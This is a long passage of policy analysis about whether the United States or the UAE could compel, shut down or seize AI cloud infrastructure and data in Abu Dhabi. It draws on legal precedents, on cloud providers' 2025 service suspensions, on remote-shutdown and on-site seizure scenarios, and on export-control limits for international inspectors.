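New York's highest court sided with the bank in October 2014, by five votes to two (White & Case, 2014). It held that a creditor who serves a freezing order on a bank's New York branch cannot use it to freeze a debtor's assets in the bank's foreign branches. This "separate entity" rule treats each branch as a separate bank for that purpose. The court gave three traditional reasons for it: foreign branches are subject to foreign law, banks should not have to pay the same debt twice, and monitoring accounts in all its branches would be too burdensome for a bank. The U.S. Court of Appeals for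 the Second Circuit then upheld Rakoff's ruling in *Motorola Credit Corp. v. Standard Chartered Bank* (2014).

The bank had obeyed the American order until the UAE made its compliance irrelevant. This is strong evidence of Emirati power over money in an account that Emirati officials control, but weaker evidence of power over data. When Microsoft holds the key in Washington State, a central bank cannot take a file from a server the way it can debit an account. The separate entity rule would not help Microsoft, because it covers bank branches, and even in this case Rakoff did not apply it to Motorola's requests for documents.

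Motorola also suspected that the UAE and Jordan had acted out of self-interest, since each had an ownership stake in Jordan Dubai Islamic Bank. Rakoff declined to speculate about their motives. An American operator might have the same suspicion about an Emirati order that benefited G42, and would find it just as hard to prove.

### Apple and the Chinese cloud rules

In China, Apple avoided a conflict by handing part of its business to a local company. A cybersecurity law that took effect in June 2017 required some companies to store Chinese users' data in the country, and licensing rules barred foreign companies from running cloud services there on their own. Apple said it had argued unsuccessfully against applying these rules to iCloud, its online storage service. It had to either accept them or stop offering iCloud in China, where it also sold and assembled a large share of its phones.

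In February 2018 Apple transferred the accounts of users in mainland China to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the government of Guizhou province. Apple also began storing those accounts' encryption keys in China. It had previously kept the keys in the United States, so Chinese police had to go through the American legal system to read a user's files.

American law did not forbid the transfer, but the Stored Communications Act limited when Apple could give Chinese officials the contents of users' accounts. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Apple had made the Guizhou company the legal owner of the data, so that officials could send their demands to that company instead of Apple. A person who helped design the arrangement told the newspaper that Apple believed this protected it under American law. Apple said it still controlled the encryption keys.

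The large cloud companies made similar changes. Microsoft's Azure opened in China in 2014 as a separate service run by a Chinese company, 21Vianet. In 2017 Amazon agreed to sell the physical equipment of its Beijing cloud to its Chinese partner, Sinnet, for up to about $300 million. Amazon said Chinese law barred foreign companies from owning or operating some of the technology.

Microsoft could make a similar transfer in Abu Dhabi by letting Core42 run a service for Emirati ministries and hold the encryption keys. But Washington has more influence over such a transfer than it had over Apple's, because it controls chip exports and G42 may be sold to American owners. Apple's approach in China would therefore be easier to copy for ordinary government files than for a large AI cluster.

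### OVHcloud between Canada and France

OVHcloud's dispute with Canada is the closest parallel to a US warrant for files in Abu Dhabi, because Canada ordered the cloud company to hand over data that French law protected. A US warrant, however, would come from the home state of the company that received it. OVHcloud is French, and its order came from Canada, where it has a subsidiary and two data centers.

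On 19 April 2024, an Ontario court ordered the French parent and the Canadian subsidiary to produce subscriber and account data linked to four internet addresses on servers in France, Britain and Australia. The police wanted the data for a national security investigation but did not ask for the contents of any communications, according to privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a post by a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands.

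France's 1968 blocking statute, broadened in 1980, forbids companies from giving certain sensitive information to foreign authorities except through official channels. Violations can bring six months in prison and a fine of up to €90,000, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*. An office in the economy ministry enforces the statute and helps companies that receive foreign demands, according to a French government reply published by the Assemblée nationale. That office warned in two letters that giving the data directly to the Canadian police would be illegal. The French justice ministry promised to speed up any formal request from Canada, and OVHcloud preserved the data in the meantime.

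Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order against both companies on 25 September 2025. She found that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada through its worldwide business, and that the investigation outweighed the French objections. She accepted that the blocking statute applied, but saw little risk of prosecution because France had rarely enforced it. She also held that the police could choose between a treaty request and a direct order. The data was due by 27 October. OVHcloud asked a higher court to review the decision and suspend the order.

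The company continued to resist the order. On 31 July 2026, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged the parent and the subsidiary with failing to comply and obstruction of justice. Both intend to contest the charges. By then, more than two years had passed since the original order, although French authorities had said they could handle a treaty request within weeks.

The Canadian subsidiary had once helped police get subscriber information for an address hosted in Germany, and the judge treated this as evidence that it controlled data held abroad. privacylawyer.ca objects that a subsidiary does not control its parent, and that passing on a request is not the same as having the power to obtain the data. By the judge's reasoning, if Microsoft's Emirati company often fetched records from the United States for local police, prosecutors in Abu Dhabi could cite that help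 to argue that it had to do so again.

OVHcloud also had a commercial reason not to obey Canada. It sells its services partly on the promise that the law of the place where data is stored will protect the data, and obeying would have undermined that promise for customers everywhere. An American company in Abu Dhabi might make the same promise to an Emirati ministry, but it could not expect its home government's support if it resisted a US order.

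### Customers that Microsoft cut off in 2025

Those disputes were mostly about access to data and money. Three events in 2025 tested whether an American provider would withdraw a service from a foreign customer, and only one of them clearly involved a duty under American law.

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, over the court's investigations of Israel and of American personnel. Americans who provided services to him risked punishment under sanctions law. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

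Microsoft denied that it had stopped or suspended services to the ICC, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both versions can be true if Khan lost his account while the rest of the court kept theirs. Microsoft's wording left open whether its own staff or the court's had disconnected him. The company had a strong reason to obey Washington, and little legal reason to refuse, because the Netherlands, where the court sits, did not threaten to punish it. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product.

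Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, lost access to its Microsoft email and other services on 22 July 2025, four days after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that no American or Indian law required the suspension and that Microsoft was relying on its own reading of the European rules. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court ruled on that argument.

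EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU, including Microsoft's Irish subsidiary, and business done in the EU, but it is less clear that they required Microsoft to cut off a customer in India. Microsoft therefore seems to have suspended the customer as a precaution rather than under a direct order. India opposed the sanctions, and Microsoft's quick reversal suggests that a host state's courts can influence a provider even before they rule.

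The Israeli case involved no known government order. The Guardian and two partner publications reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored large numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure servers in Europe. Microsoft began an inquiry and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, because Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

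Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records without looking at the customer's content, so a provider can sometimes find evidence of misuse without reading stored files. But The Guardian reported that the unit had apparently moved the data out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the August report, so the shutdown came too late to keep the data from the unit.

In April 2025, before the report about Khan's email, Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. Neither that promise nor its later pledge in Canada clearly covers sanctions on one official, and neither would stop Microsoft from ending a service for its own reasons. An Emirati ministry that wanted protection in both cases would need a contract that limited Microsoft's right to suspend the ministry's account.

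### What the transparency reports count

The public disputes are a small sample of the demands governments make. Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon regularly publish transparency reports with the number of government requests they received and how often they disclosed data.

According to Microsoft's *The CLOUD Act*, a briefing for customers, disclosures of foreign business customers' content to US law enforcement have amounted to 0.008% of the demands Microsoft receives each year. Microsoft has received roughly 50,000 to 60,000 law enforcement demands a year, so this would be about four or five disclosures a year worldwide. None involved a public-sector customer. As of 2025, Amazon's cloud business reported that it had given US law enforcement no business or government content stored outside the United States since it began counting in 2020.

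If these figures are right, a warrant that led Microsoft to give an Abu Dhabi ministry's files to American prosecutors would be unprecedented. But the figures cover only content, so they would leave out a ministry's usage logs, which an investigation into AI chips might need most. They also count only disclosures, so they omit demands that prosecutors withdrew or Microsoft defeated. Microsoft reports intelligence orders separately, in broad ranges and after a delay.

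Microsoft's briefing gives no figure for the UAE. Country tables in transparency reports can show how many requests a provider received from Emirati authorities and what share led to disclosure, but neither number is a very good measure of Emirati power over data. A low count might mean the authorities seldom want data from American companies, or that they can get it more easily from somebody else.

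Emirati authorities might ask an Emirati bank, a carrier or Core42 for the same records, or make a suspect unlock a phone. None of those demands would appear in Microsoft's or Google's counts of government requests. A request that goes through the US government under a treaty may be counted as American, because an American authority serves it on the provider. One request can also cover many accounts, so the counts don't show how many people were affected.

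The share of requests that a provider answers is also ambiguous. A provider might reject a request because it conflicts with American law, the form is incomplete or the account does not exist. Some reports count disclosing a name and address the same as disclosing stored files. The number of disclosures may also be a poor measure of who has access to data. The New York Times found that Apple had reported giving Chinese authorities account contents in only nine cases in the three years after China's cybersecurity law took effect. That count would not include any data officials obtained from the Guizhou company without Apple's help.

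### Testing for a pattern

The table compares the main disputes. "Able to act directly" means that a state could get what it wanted without the company's cooperation.

| Case | Source of the demand | Larger formal penalty | Able to act directly | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackBerry | Emirati regulator | UAE | UAE could block the service but not read the messages | Reached a secret settlement |
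| Standard Chartered | US freezing order, against Emirati banking duties | Unclear | UAE | Obeyed the US order, lost the money and won relief in New York |
| Apple in China | Chinese law | China | China could block the service | Moved accounts and keys to a local company |
| OVHcloud | Canadian order, against a French ban | Canada | France, for data stored there | Refused the order and offered the treaty route |
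| ICC prosecutor | US sanctions | United States | No | Kept serving the court while the prosecutor lost access |
| Nayara | EU sanctions of disputed reach | EU | No | Suspended services, then restored them after a lawsuit |
| Israeli unit | No known government order | None | No | Ended some services under its own terms |

Several of these companies acted to avoid the larger penalty. RIM risked losing its Emirati customers, Apple risked losing iCloud in China, and Microsoft risked breaking American sanctions law by serving Khan. No other government threatened them with a comparable penalty.

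The size of the penalties does not explain OVHcloud's choice so easily. In Canada, failing to obey a production order can bring a fine of up to C$250,000, and an individual who obstructs justice can face up to ten years in prison. Both exceed the French penalties, but the company refused the Canadian order. Its executives may have cared more about French officials and the company's reputation for protecting data. That is plausible, but if every lost customer and strained relationship counts as a penalty, penalties can explain almost any choice after the fact.

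Acting first is most useful to a state that can take the money or the data itself. The UAE never persuaded Standard Chartered to pay, because it did not have to. Its power to act first therefore explains what happened to the bank's money better than it explains the bank's conduct. In the other cases, the state still needed the company to change something. Canada has already brought charges against OVHcloud, but the charges had not produced the data by the end of July 2026.

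Restructuring requires time, a suitable local partner and a home state that will allow it. Apple had all three, and it faced a predictable legal conflict that would have continued for years. Microsoft could not easily restructure after receiving a warrant, because moving the files or giving away the keys at that point could look like obstruction. If Microsoft wants to restructure in Abu Dhabi, it would have to do so before a particular dispute begins.

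A company's nationality may predict its choice better than any of these explanations. OVHcloud followed French law, and Khan lost his account under American sanctions while Microsoft kept serving the court. In both cases the home state had made its position clear and could enforce it against the company's headquarters and senior executives. RIM, Amazon and Apple accommodated a host state when their home states had not clearly forbidden it. By that pattern, Microsoft would probably obey a US warrant for an Emirati ministry's files, and would also obey most Emirati orders that did not conflict with American law.

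Seven cases cannot establish such a rule. Microsoft accounts for three of them, and Amazon, Apple and Microsoft made their changes in China in response to similar rules, so the cases are not independent. The results also fit several explanations. In Khan's case, for example, Washington was both Microsoft's home government and the state with the larger penalty, so it is unclear which mattered more. None of the seven involved a company whose employees had to choose between risking an American contempt order and years in an Emirati prison.

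The cases are also unusual because the public learned about them. A telecoms ban affects half a million users and a court fight leaves a record, but companies that obey a secret warrant or a security official's unwritten request do not appear in the table. Companies therefore probably resist less often than the known cases suggest, and these cases cannot show which government gets more of what it asks for in secret.

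## Which government can stop or seize the machines

An American operator can stop most cloud services in Abu Dhabi from the United States within hours. Emirati officials can stop the same services by cutting the power, and can then keep the hardware. Restarting a service is harder for either side, because the operator needs the building and its electricity, and whoever holds the building needs the operator's software.

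The US government cannot switch off the machines itself, so it would have to order the operator to act. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that stop working unless they receive a new licence every few days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar design from the research organization RAND, in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. But the same paper calls controls built into hardware largely theoretical, and new chips take years to design and even longer to replace old ones.

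### What an operator can do from abroad

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists enforcement among the roles cloud providers could play in regulating AI, because a provider can restrict a customer's access to computing power. The table shows five ways to do this. The times are estimates, except for the 30-day limit.

| Action | Time to take effect | What keeps working |
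|---|---|---|
| Revoke accounts | Minutes to hours | Machines already running, unless the operator stops them too |
| Withdraw the central management software | Minutes in the operator's own cloud, up to 30 days in some local versions | Existing machines, for a while |
| Withhold encryption keys | Minutes to hours | Data whose keys the customer holds |
| Stop signed updates | Weeks to months | Everything, with a growing number of security flaws |
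| End technical support | Whenever something breaks | Everything that local staff can repair |

Cloud software checks a user's identity at login and then issues a temporary pass, which often lasts about an hour. If the operator closes the user's account during that time, the user may be able to keep working until the pass expires.

The central management software, or control plane, starts and stops machines and assigns work to them. In its own cloud, Microsoft could use this software to shut down every machine a customer rents.

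Microsoft also sells Azure Local, a version of its cloud that runs in a customer's own building. According to Microsoft's *Azure Local FAQ*, the standard version must connect to Microsoft's cloud at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, existing virtual machines keep running, but the customer cannot create new ones. Microsoft could therefore cut the connection to stop a customer from expanding after a month, without shutting down its current work.

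A disconnected version became available in February 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). It puts the management software in the customer's building, so Microsoft cannot withdraw it remotely. Microsoft issues a monthly update package that the customer can install without an internet connection. Updates carry a digital signature proving who made them, so nobody else can easily supply a substitute.

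If Microsoft withheld the packages, the system would keep running, but with flaws that Microsoft had fixed for everyone else. Microsoft could also refuse to renew the customer's licence. It already limits who can buy this version. *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local* (Gaynor, 2026) reports that customers must justify their need to Microsoft and accept fewer services.

### The keys to Abu Dhabi's government cloud

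In March 2025 the Abu Dhabi government signed a multiyear agreement with Microsoft and Core42 for a "sovereign cloud". Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi signs sovereign cloud deal with Microsoft and G42* reports that the cloud will handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day between public bodies, companies and residents. Gulf News' *With AI and data explosion, creating ‘sovereign cloud’ is the key* reports that Core42 is moving more than 47 government entities to the public cloud.

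The service runs on Azure. Core42 adds an application called Insight, which flags any of an agency's settings that don't comply with Emirati rules. Core42 says this gives customers sovereignty as well as local storage. But Insight does not appear to replace Azure's management software, so Microsoft could probably stop the service as it could any other on Azure.

Agencies have more control over their encryption keys. Azure can store a customer's keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device, inside a Microsoft data center. Microsoft says its staff cannot read these keys and only the customer can decide who uses them. Microsoft is also testing a service that lets customers keep keys outside its data centers, in devices they own. A customer can disconnect such a device at any time, which stops Azure from using the key.

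Core42 lists external devices with customer-managed keys as part of its service. Fast Company Middle East's *How Core42 is powering digital sovereignty in the UAE* gives customers' wish to manage their own keys as one reason for the design. It is unclear how many Abu Dhabi agencies use external devices, or who operates them, the agencies or Core42.

An agency with its own encryption key can stop Microsoft from reading its stored files, but it cannot stop Microsoft from shutting down the service. The encrypted files would still be on Microsoft's disks, and the agency would need Azure's software to find and open them. To keep working without Microsoft, it would need a separate copy made before the dispute began.

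Microsoft's machines may still handle readable data while a file is in use, because when someone opens the file, the agency's device unlocks a working key and returns it to Azure. Azure Confidential Computing, which Core42 also lists, can keep that data in a protected part of the processor. An agency worried about an American warrant would need both its own key device and confidential computing.

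Core42 recommends its sovereign public cloud only for open and confidential data. For secret and top-secret data it sells Signature Private Cloud, which Microsoft could not shut down. This service runs in G42's own data centers on OpenStack, which is open-source cloud software. Core42 says that staff in the UAE manage the keys, nobody can administer the system remotely, and some versions have no outside connection.

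Core42 also says the system has no foreign-controlled software in its critical path. This is probably overstated, because its version of OpenStack comes from Red Hat, which IBM owns, and Nvidia's chips need Nvidia's software. But neither company has to approve the system's daily operation, so the US government could make the system harder to maintain and expand but could not stop it quickly.

### What the host can do on site

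Data centers concentrate their chips in a few buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that this lets an operator cut power to every chip in a facility from a single point. Emirati officials could cut the power there or through the utility. Backup generators might keep the machines running for a time, but officials on site could switch those off too.

In March 2026, an Iranian drone strike started a fire at an Amazon data center in the UAE. Cyber Security News reports that local fire departments shut off both the power and the generators while they fought it. Amazon then needed permission to restore power, according to Tom's Hardware. The authorities were protecting the site rather than coercing the company, but they would be just as physically able to cut the electricity in a dispute.

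Operators could not easily replace the Emirati grid. At full capacity, the planned AI campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

Officials could also order Emirati carriers to cut the site's network links. This would stop customers elsewhere from using the machines and block the operator's remote commands. If the UAE wanted to seize working machines with their data intact, it would probably cut the network before the operator could lock the accounts or delete files. An operator that expected a seizure would try to act before the cut, so whichever side moved first would have a large advantage.

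The UAE can also bar staff from the site, cancel their visas or detain them. Microsoft had nearly 100 engineers in the UAE in late 2025. Detained engineers could explain how the equipment worked, but Microsoft could revoke their passwords from the United States. Losing local staff would hurt the operator most when somebody had to replace a part or inspect a damaged rack.

Taking over a Khazna building might require little force, because the landlord already controls the entrance. Emirati law gives prosecutors broad power to seize evidence, though a permanent takeover might need a different legal basis. Sam Winter-Levy, one of the researchers who criticized the July chip rule, told Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* that Gulf states could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers "or even try to seize control of the chips".

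### What seized chips are worth

AI chips can work without Microsoft's cloud. Engineers could erase the servers, install OpenStack or other free software, and run openly available AI models. Core42 already runs a cloud this way with Nvidia chips, so it has some of the skills needed. Core42 would lose any proprietary models that the operator had deleted or encrypted, and it might need weeks or months to rebuild a large cluster, because thousands of chips must work together over a specialized network.

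G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, so the UAE might only have to remove OpenAI and Oracle as operators. At Microsoft's sites, it would have to take another company's property.

Without replacements, a cluster would decline slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced more than half to the chips. At that rate, chip faults would affect roughly one chip in ten over a year. Many of these faults would not ruin the chip, and engineers could take spare parts from other machines.

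Russian airlines have used spare parts this way to keep Western planes flying despite sanctions. Seized chips would probably lose value faster than planes because better chips come out so often. The H100 came out only about two years after the A100.

Seized chips would therefore be useful for several years, but more for running existing models than for competing with the newest American clusters.

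### The Iranian strikes and the new campus plan

American operators also depend on the UAE and the US military to protect their buildings from attack. On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began airstrikes on Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. Two of Amazon's three availability zones in the UAE, each a group of data centers with its own power and network, went offline. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

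The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply (Fortune, 2026), and water used to fight the fires did further damage. In September Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the Emirati zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the company as saying that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment in cooperation with the authorities.

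Amazon's experience shows a risk of keeping data in the country. An Emirati hospital that obeyed a strict localization rule might have no copy of its data abroad to restore. Backups in other Emirati cities would help after a single drone strike, but they might not help in a wider war or if Microsoft closed all the hospital's accounts.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon because the company supported the US military. American ownership had therefore helped make Amazon's sites a target, even though they were in the UAE. In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that identified Stargate UAE as another possible target and showed a map of its location near Al Dhafra Air Base.

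The American troops at Al Dhafra can help defend Abu Dhabi, as they did in January 2022 when they fired Patriot interceptors at missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi movement. But the base also attracts attacks, and Iran targeted it during the 2026 war. The troops are there with the UAE's consent, so Washington could not use them to seize a data center without attacking its partner.

Emirati officials are considering protecting the rest of the campus by spreading it across the country, putting some buildings underground and housing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The redesign includes drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete. Stargate UAE's first phase would also get some added protection.

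Dispersing the campus would make it harder for an attacker to destroy all of it, and Emirati officials would have to secure more sites in a dispute. It would make little difference to an operator that could close accounts at every site from the United States. But underground buildings with Emirati air defenses would make American companies more dependent on Emirati forces. If the UAE withdrew those defenses, an operator might have to leave even if nobody ordered it to.

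### What each side would lose

The table compares what the two sides have at stake. The figures mix money already spent with plans and pledges, so they cannot simply be added together.

| Stake | Size | Who would lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chips in the UAE | Equivalent of up to 81,900 A100s, including those licensed in 2025 | Microsoft, if the UAE kept them |
| Microsoft's spending, 2023 to 2029 | $15.2 billion | Microsoft, for the part it could not recover |
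| Stargate UAE | $30 billion for 1 gigawatt | Mostly G42, which is reportedly paying for it |
| Future chip deliveries | Up to 500,000 a year | G42 and American companies in the UAE |
| Abu Dhabi's government cloud | More than 11 million interactions a day | Emirati agencies and residents |
| Emirati investment in the United States | $1.4 trillion pledged | Both countries |

The first batch of advanced chips for the campus has arrived, according to a 2026 UAE Embassy statement quoted in Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. The Abu Dhabi company Aleria has deployed 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026), though Aleria's expansion includes a data center in the United States.

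The full campus would need far more chips. Fast Company Middle East cites researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that 5 gigawatts could power 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. Delivering that many would take five years at the maximum rate, even if every chip went to the campus. If Washington stopped the shipments, it would also disrupt American companies' plans, because they would receive 80% of the chips and G42 only 20%, according to SemiAnalysis.

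Microsoft could survive the loss of its Emirati business. Its planned spending there over seven years is a small fraction of the $220 billion that Amazon, a company of comparable size, has committed to capital spending in 2026 alone. Leaving might not raise Microsoft's costs much. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared hypothetical 100-megawatt data centers in the UAE and the United States and found similar total costs, though little public data was available.

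That comparison leaves out how long it takes to connect a very large site to the grid. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* argues that slow permits and grid bottlenecks in the United States make Gulf sites increasingly indispensable. Location also matters. The U.S. Department of Commerce says the campus would let American companies offer fast services to nearly half the world's population. An operator forced out of Abu Dhabi would therefore probably lose more in time and customers than in construction costs.

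The Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States is about 90 times Microsoft's planned spending in the UAE. TNW reports that the UAE says it is investing ahead of schedule. The pledge gives Abu Dhabi influence because the emirate could slow or redirect new investment. But Emirati money already invested in the United States gives Washington influence over Abu Dhabi, since the president can freeze foreign assets in an emergency, as Jimmy Carter did with billions of dollars of Iranian government assets in 1979.

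American officers can also reach some Emirati computing power. TNW (2026) reports that Core42 leased 20 megawatts of capacity in a converted office building in Minneapolis. If the UAE seized Microsoft's servers in Abu Dhabi, Washington could retaliate against Core42's servers in Minneapolis, though that would not return Microsoft's machines.

The UAE would suffer more in a complete break, because it would lose public services quickly and new chips later. But shutting down a partner government's services could drive other countries away from American cloud providers. War on the Rocks describes American leverage from AI infrastructure in the Gulf as fragile and warns that such arrangements could become "single points of failure".

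### A dispute after a day, a month and a year

Suppose the US government believes that Abu Dhabi is secretly giving a Chinese laboratory access to advanced chips. It orders Microsoft to stop serving the Abu Dhabi government, and Emirati officials respond by seizing a Khazna building full of Microsoft's servers. No government has had this kind of fight with a hyperscaler, so what follows is inferred from how the systems work and what each side could lose.

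After one day, Washington would have more control over the service and Abu Dhabi more control over the equipment. Microsoft could have closed the Abu Dhabi government's accounts and stopped its machines before officials secured the building. Even agencies that held their own keys would be unable to use files stored only on Azure. Many online services would be down, though anything on Signature Private Cloud should still work. Abu Dhabi's services app has cut in-person visits by 90%, according to the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement, so government offices might struggle if people had to visit in person again.

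If Emirati officials had cut the network before Microsoft acted, they would have saved more data, and some machines might still be running. But the public could not reach those machines from outside, and the software might soon fail because it could no longer check users' identities.

After one month, Core42 could have restored the most important services on other machines if the agencies had kept usable backups. Its engineers might also have erased some of the seized servers to run free software on them. Any agency using the standard version of Azure Local would be near the software's 30-day limit. Washington would probably have stopped chip deliveries, and Abu Dhabi might have suspended payments and new investments. If Emirati police had detained Microsoft employees, their release would probably be Washington's most urgent demand.

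Both governments would have strong reasons to settle by then. Abu Dhabi would want chips and reliable services, and Washington would want to protect its citizens, its companies' property and its military cooperation. The most likely compromise would restore Microsoft's service in return for tighter checks on who used the chips.

If the dispute were still unsettled after a year, most of the seized chips would probably still work, but the campus might have gone without up to 500,000 new ones. Abu Dhabi might be buying Chinese replacements. Microsoft would have moved its other customers elsewhere and written off the equipment. G42 would have little reason to keep reporting to Washington, so American officials could know less about how the chips were being used than before the dispute.

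## Who could let inspectors in

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the largest AI training runs and set up an international agency to check that nobody exceeds the limit. The agency wants to send a team, including a Chinese national, to a site that Microsoft runs in a Khazna building in Abu Dhabi. The team would try to find out how many chips are there, who has been using them, and whether anyone has trained a model above the limit.

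### Getting in, and learning something inside

The UAE would have to agree before inspectors could enter. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so an agreement between the United States and China would not bind the UAE. The inspectors would need Emirati visas, and under the *Lotus* rule they could not use official powers in the country without its permission. American officials face the same limit. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out what the export regulations cover, allows them to investigate abroad and check on goods after shipment, but they must act with due care and follow the host country's laws "to the extent possible".

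Employees at the site need the UAE's permission too, because giving the inspectors a list of chips without it could be a crime under Article 178 of the penal code.

Once inside, the inspectors would learn little without Microsoft's help. They could count racks, read power meters and photograph labels, but they could not tell whether the chips had been used over the past month to train one huge model or to answer customers' questions. Microsoft has the inventory, the usage logs, the software and the engineers who can explain them.

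With Microsoft's inventory, inspectors could check a very large site quickly. They could pick chips at random from the inventory and confirm that each was in the recorded rack. If 1% of the entries were false, checking 300 chips would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, whether the site had 10,000 chips or 100,000. To find chips that Microsoft had left out, they would also have to pick racks at random and compare the chips in them with the inventory, so they would need the right to open any room.

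Checking what the chips have been doing is harder. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights they are working on. The company training the model would keep enough records of each run to prove to inspectors how it had produced those weights. Emirati officials could not reconstruct such records by searching the building, so inspectors would need to get them from Microsoft or its customers. Inspectors might also need US permission to see some of the technology involved.

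### What an inspector may see without a US licence

American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a shipment to that person's country, known as a deemed export. In Abu Dhabi the equivalent is a deemed reexport, which applies only to people who are neither American nor Emirati. If a Microsoft engineer there explained controlled technology to a Chinese inspector, BIS would treat the conversation as a shipment to China. BIS goes by the inspector's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so someone born in China who later became a Canadian citizen would normally count as Canadian.

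Most of the information inspectors would want is probably not export-controlled. Looking at a machine counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code, and BIS defines technology as information necessary for tasks such as developing, producing, operating or repairing an item. Knowing that a building has 20,000 Nvidia chips, or seeing a log of who used them and when, does not help anyone make or run such chips. Microsoft would have to be more careful with logs that contained a customer's technical files, such as the design of a military sensor.

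*Deemed Exports FAQs*, an archived BIS page, counted information as technology for the "use" of a product only if it covered operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing together. The current definition of technology also lists these activities separately, so Microsoft would be unwise to rely on the old guidance when deciding whether to hand over a repair manual.

The eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, the text of the regulation as of June 2026, requires companies to have a licence to send advanced-chip technology anywhere in the world, but it exempts deemed exports and deemed reexports. An engineer could therefore explain how a cluster works to a Chinese inspector without a licence under that section. But sending or carrying the same information to China in a document would be an ordinary reexport, which the exemption does not cover.

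The table shows how the rules would probably apply to a Chinese inspector in Abu Dhabi who does not work for a blacklisted organization or the Chinese military.

| What the inspector does | US licence needed? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counts racks and reads serial numbers | Probably not | This reveals no controlled technology |
| Reads logs of who used the chips | Probably not | The same, if the logs contain no technical files |
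| Hears how engineers run and repair a cluster | Probably not | The chip rules exempt deemed reexports |
| Reads the source code of security software | Possibly | Encryption has separate controls |
| Takes a controlled manual to Beijing | Yes | This is an ordinary reexport |
| Receives the weights of an advanced closed model | Yes, on the text of the rule | The exemption covers only certain employees |

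BIS created a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration does not enforce that rule, but the control was still in the regulations in June 2026. An operator that gave weights to an inspector would be relying on a non-enforcement policy that BIS could reverse.

An Iranian or North Korean inspector would face tighter limits. According to the National Law Review, advanced-chip technology is also subject to antiterrorism controls, which do not exempt deemed exports or reexports. Part 744's restrictions on blacklisted organizations and certain military uses would still apply to inspectors of any nationality.

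Encryption would not solve the problem of taking files home. Sending unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if the sender encrypts it end to end to the required standard and does not intentionally store it in a D:5 country such as China. An agency could keep encrypted files in Geneva, but giving a Chinese inspector the key to controlled files could require a licence.

BIS has already solved a similar problem for chemical weapons inspectors. eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* lets them see American equipment and hear about controlled technology at an inspection site without an individual licence, as long as business information is kept confidential. AI inspectors have no equivalent exemption, but BIS could create one quickly.

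Until then, Washington might be able to use another part of the same section, which covers US government programs with international organizations. The agreement would have to be in force, the head of the responsible US department would have to authorize the release in writing, and Microsoft would need a contract with a US department to provide the items. A willing administration could probably arrange this for a few sites.

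### If the UAE orders access without a licence

Emirati officials might order Microsoft to show the inspectors something that needs an American licence BIS has not granted. Under Part 734, obeying a foreign law does not excuse anyone from the export regulations. The regulations also require permission for any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person". Read literally, this requirement could cover the engineer who explains the technology, the Khazna manager who unlocks the cabinet, the official who gave the order and the inspector who looks inside.

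Microsoft would be the easiest to punish. BIS can fine a company without proving that it meant to break the rules, although a criminal conviction requires a willful violation. Microsoft could ask for leniency because its staff had faced arrest, but BIS would not have to grant it. Emirati officials would probably have immunity in American courts for official acts, and the inspector might have immunity under the agreement. Washington could respond indirectly by removing G42 from the list of approved entities or returning the UAE to a less trusted country group.

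Microsoft's liability would depend on what its employees did. If Emirati police opened the cabinets while Microsoft's staff stood aside, the company could argue that it had not caused the release. That argument would be much weaker if an engineer then answered the inspectors' questions. Before any visit, Microsoft could cover sensitive equipment, close certain screens and tell employees which subjects they may discuss. Arms inspectors call this managed access, and companies use it to protect trade secrets and to comply with export rules.

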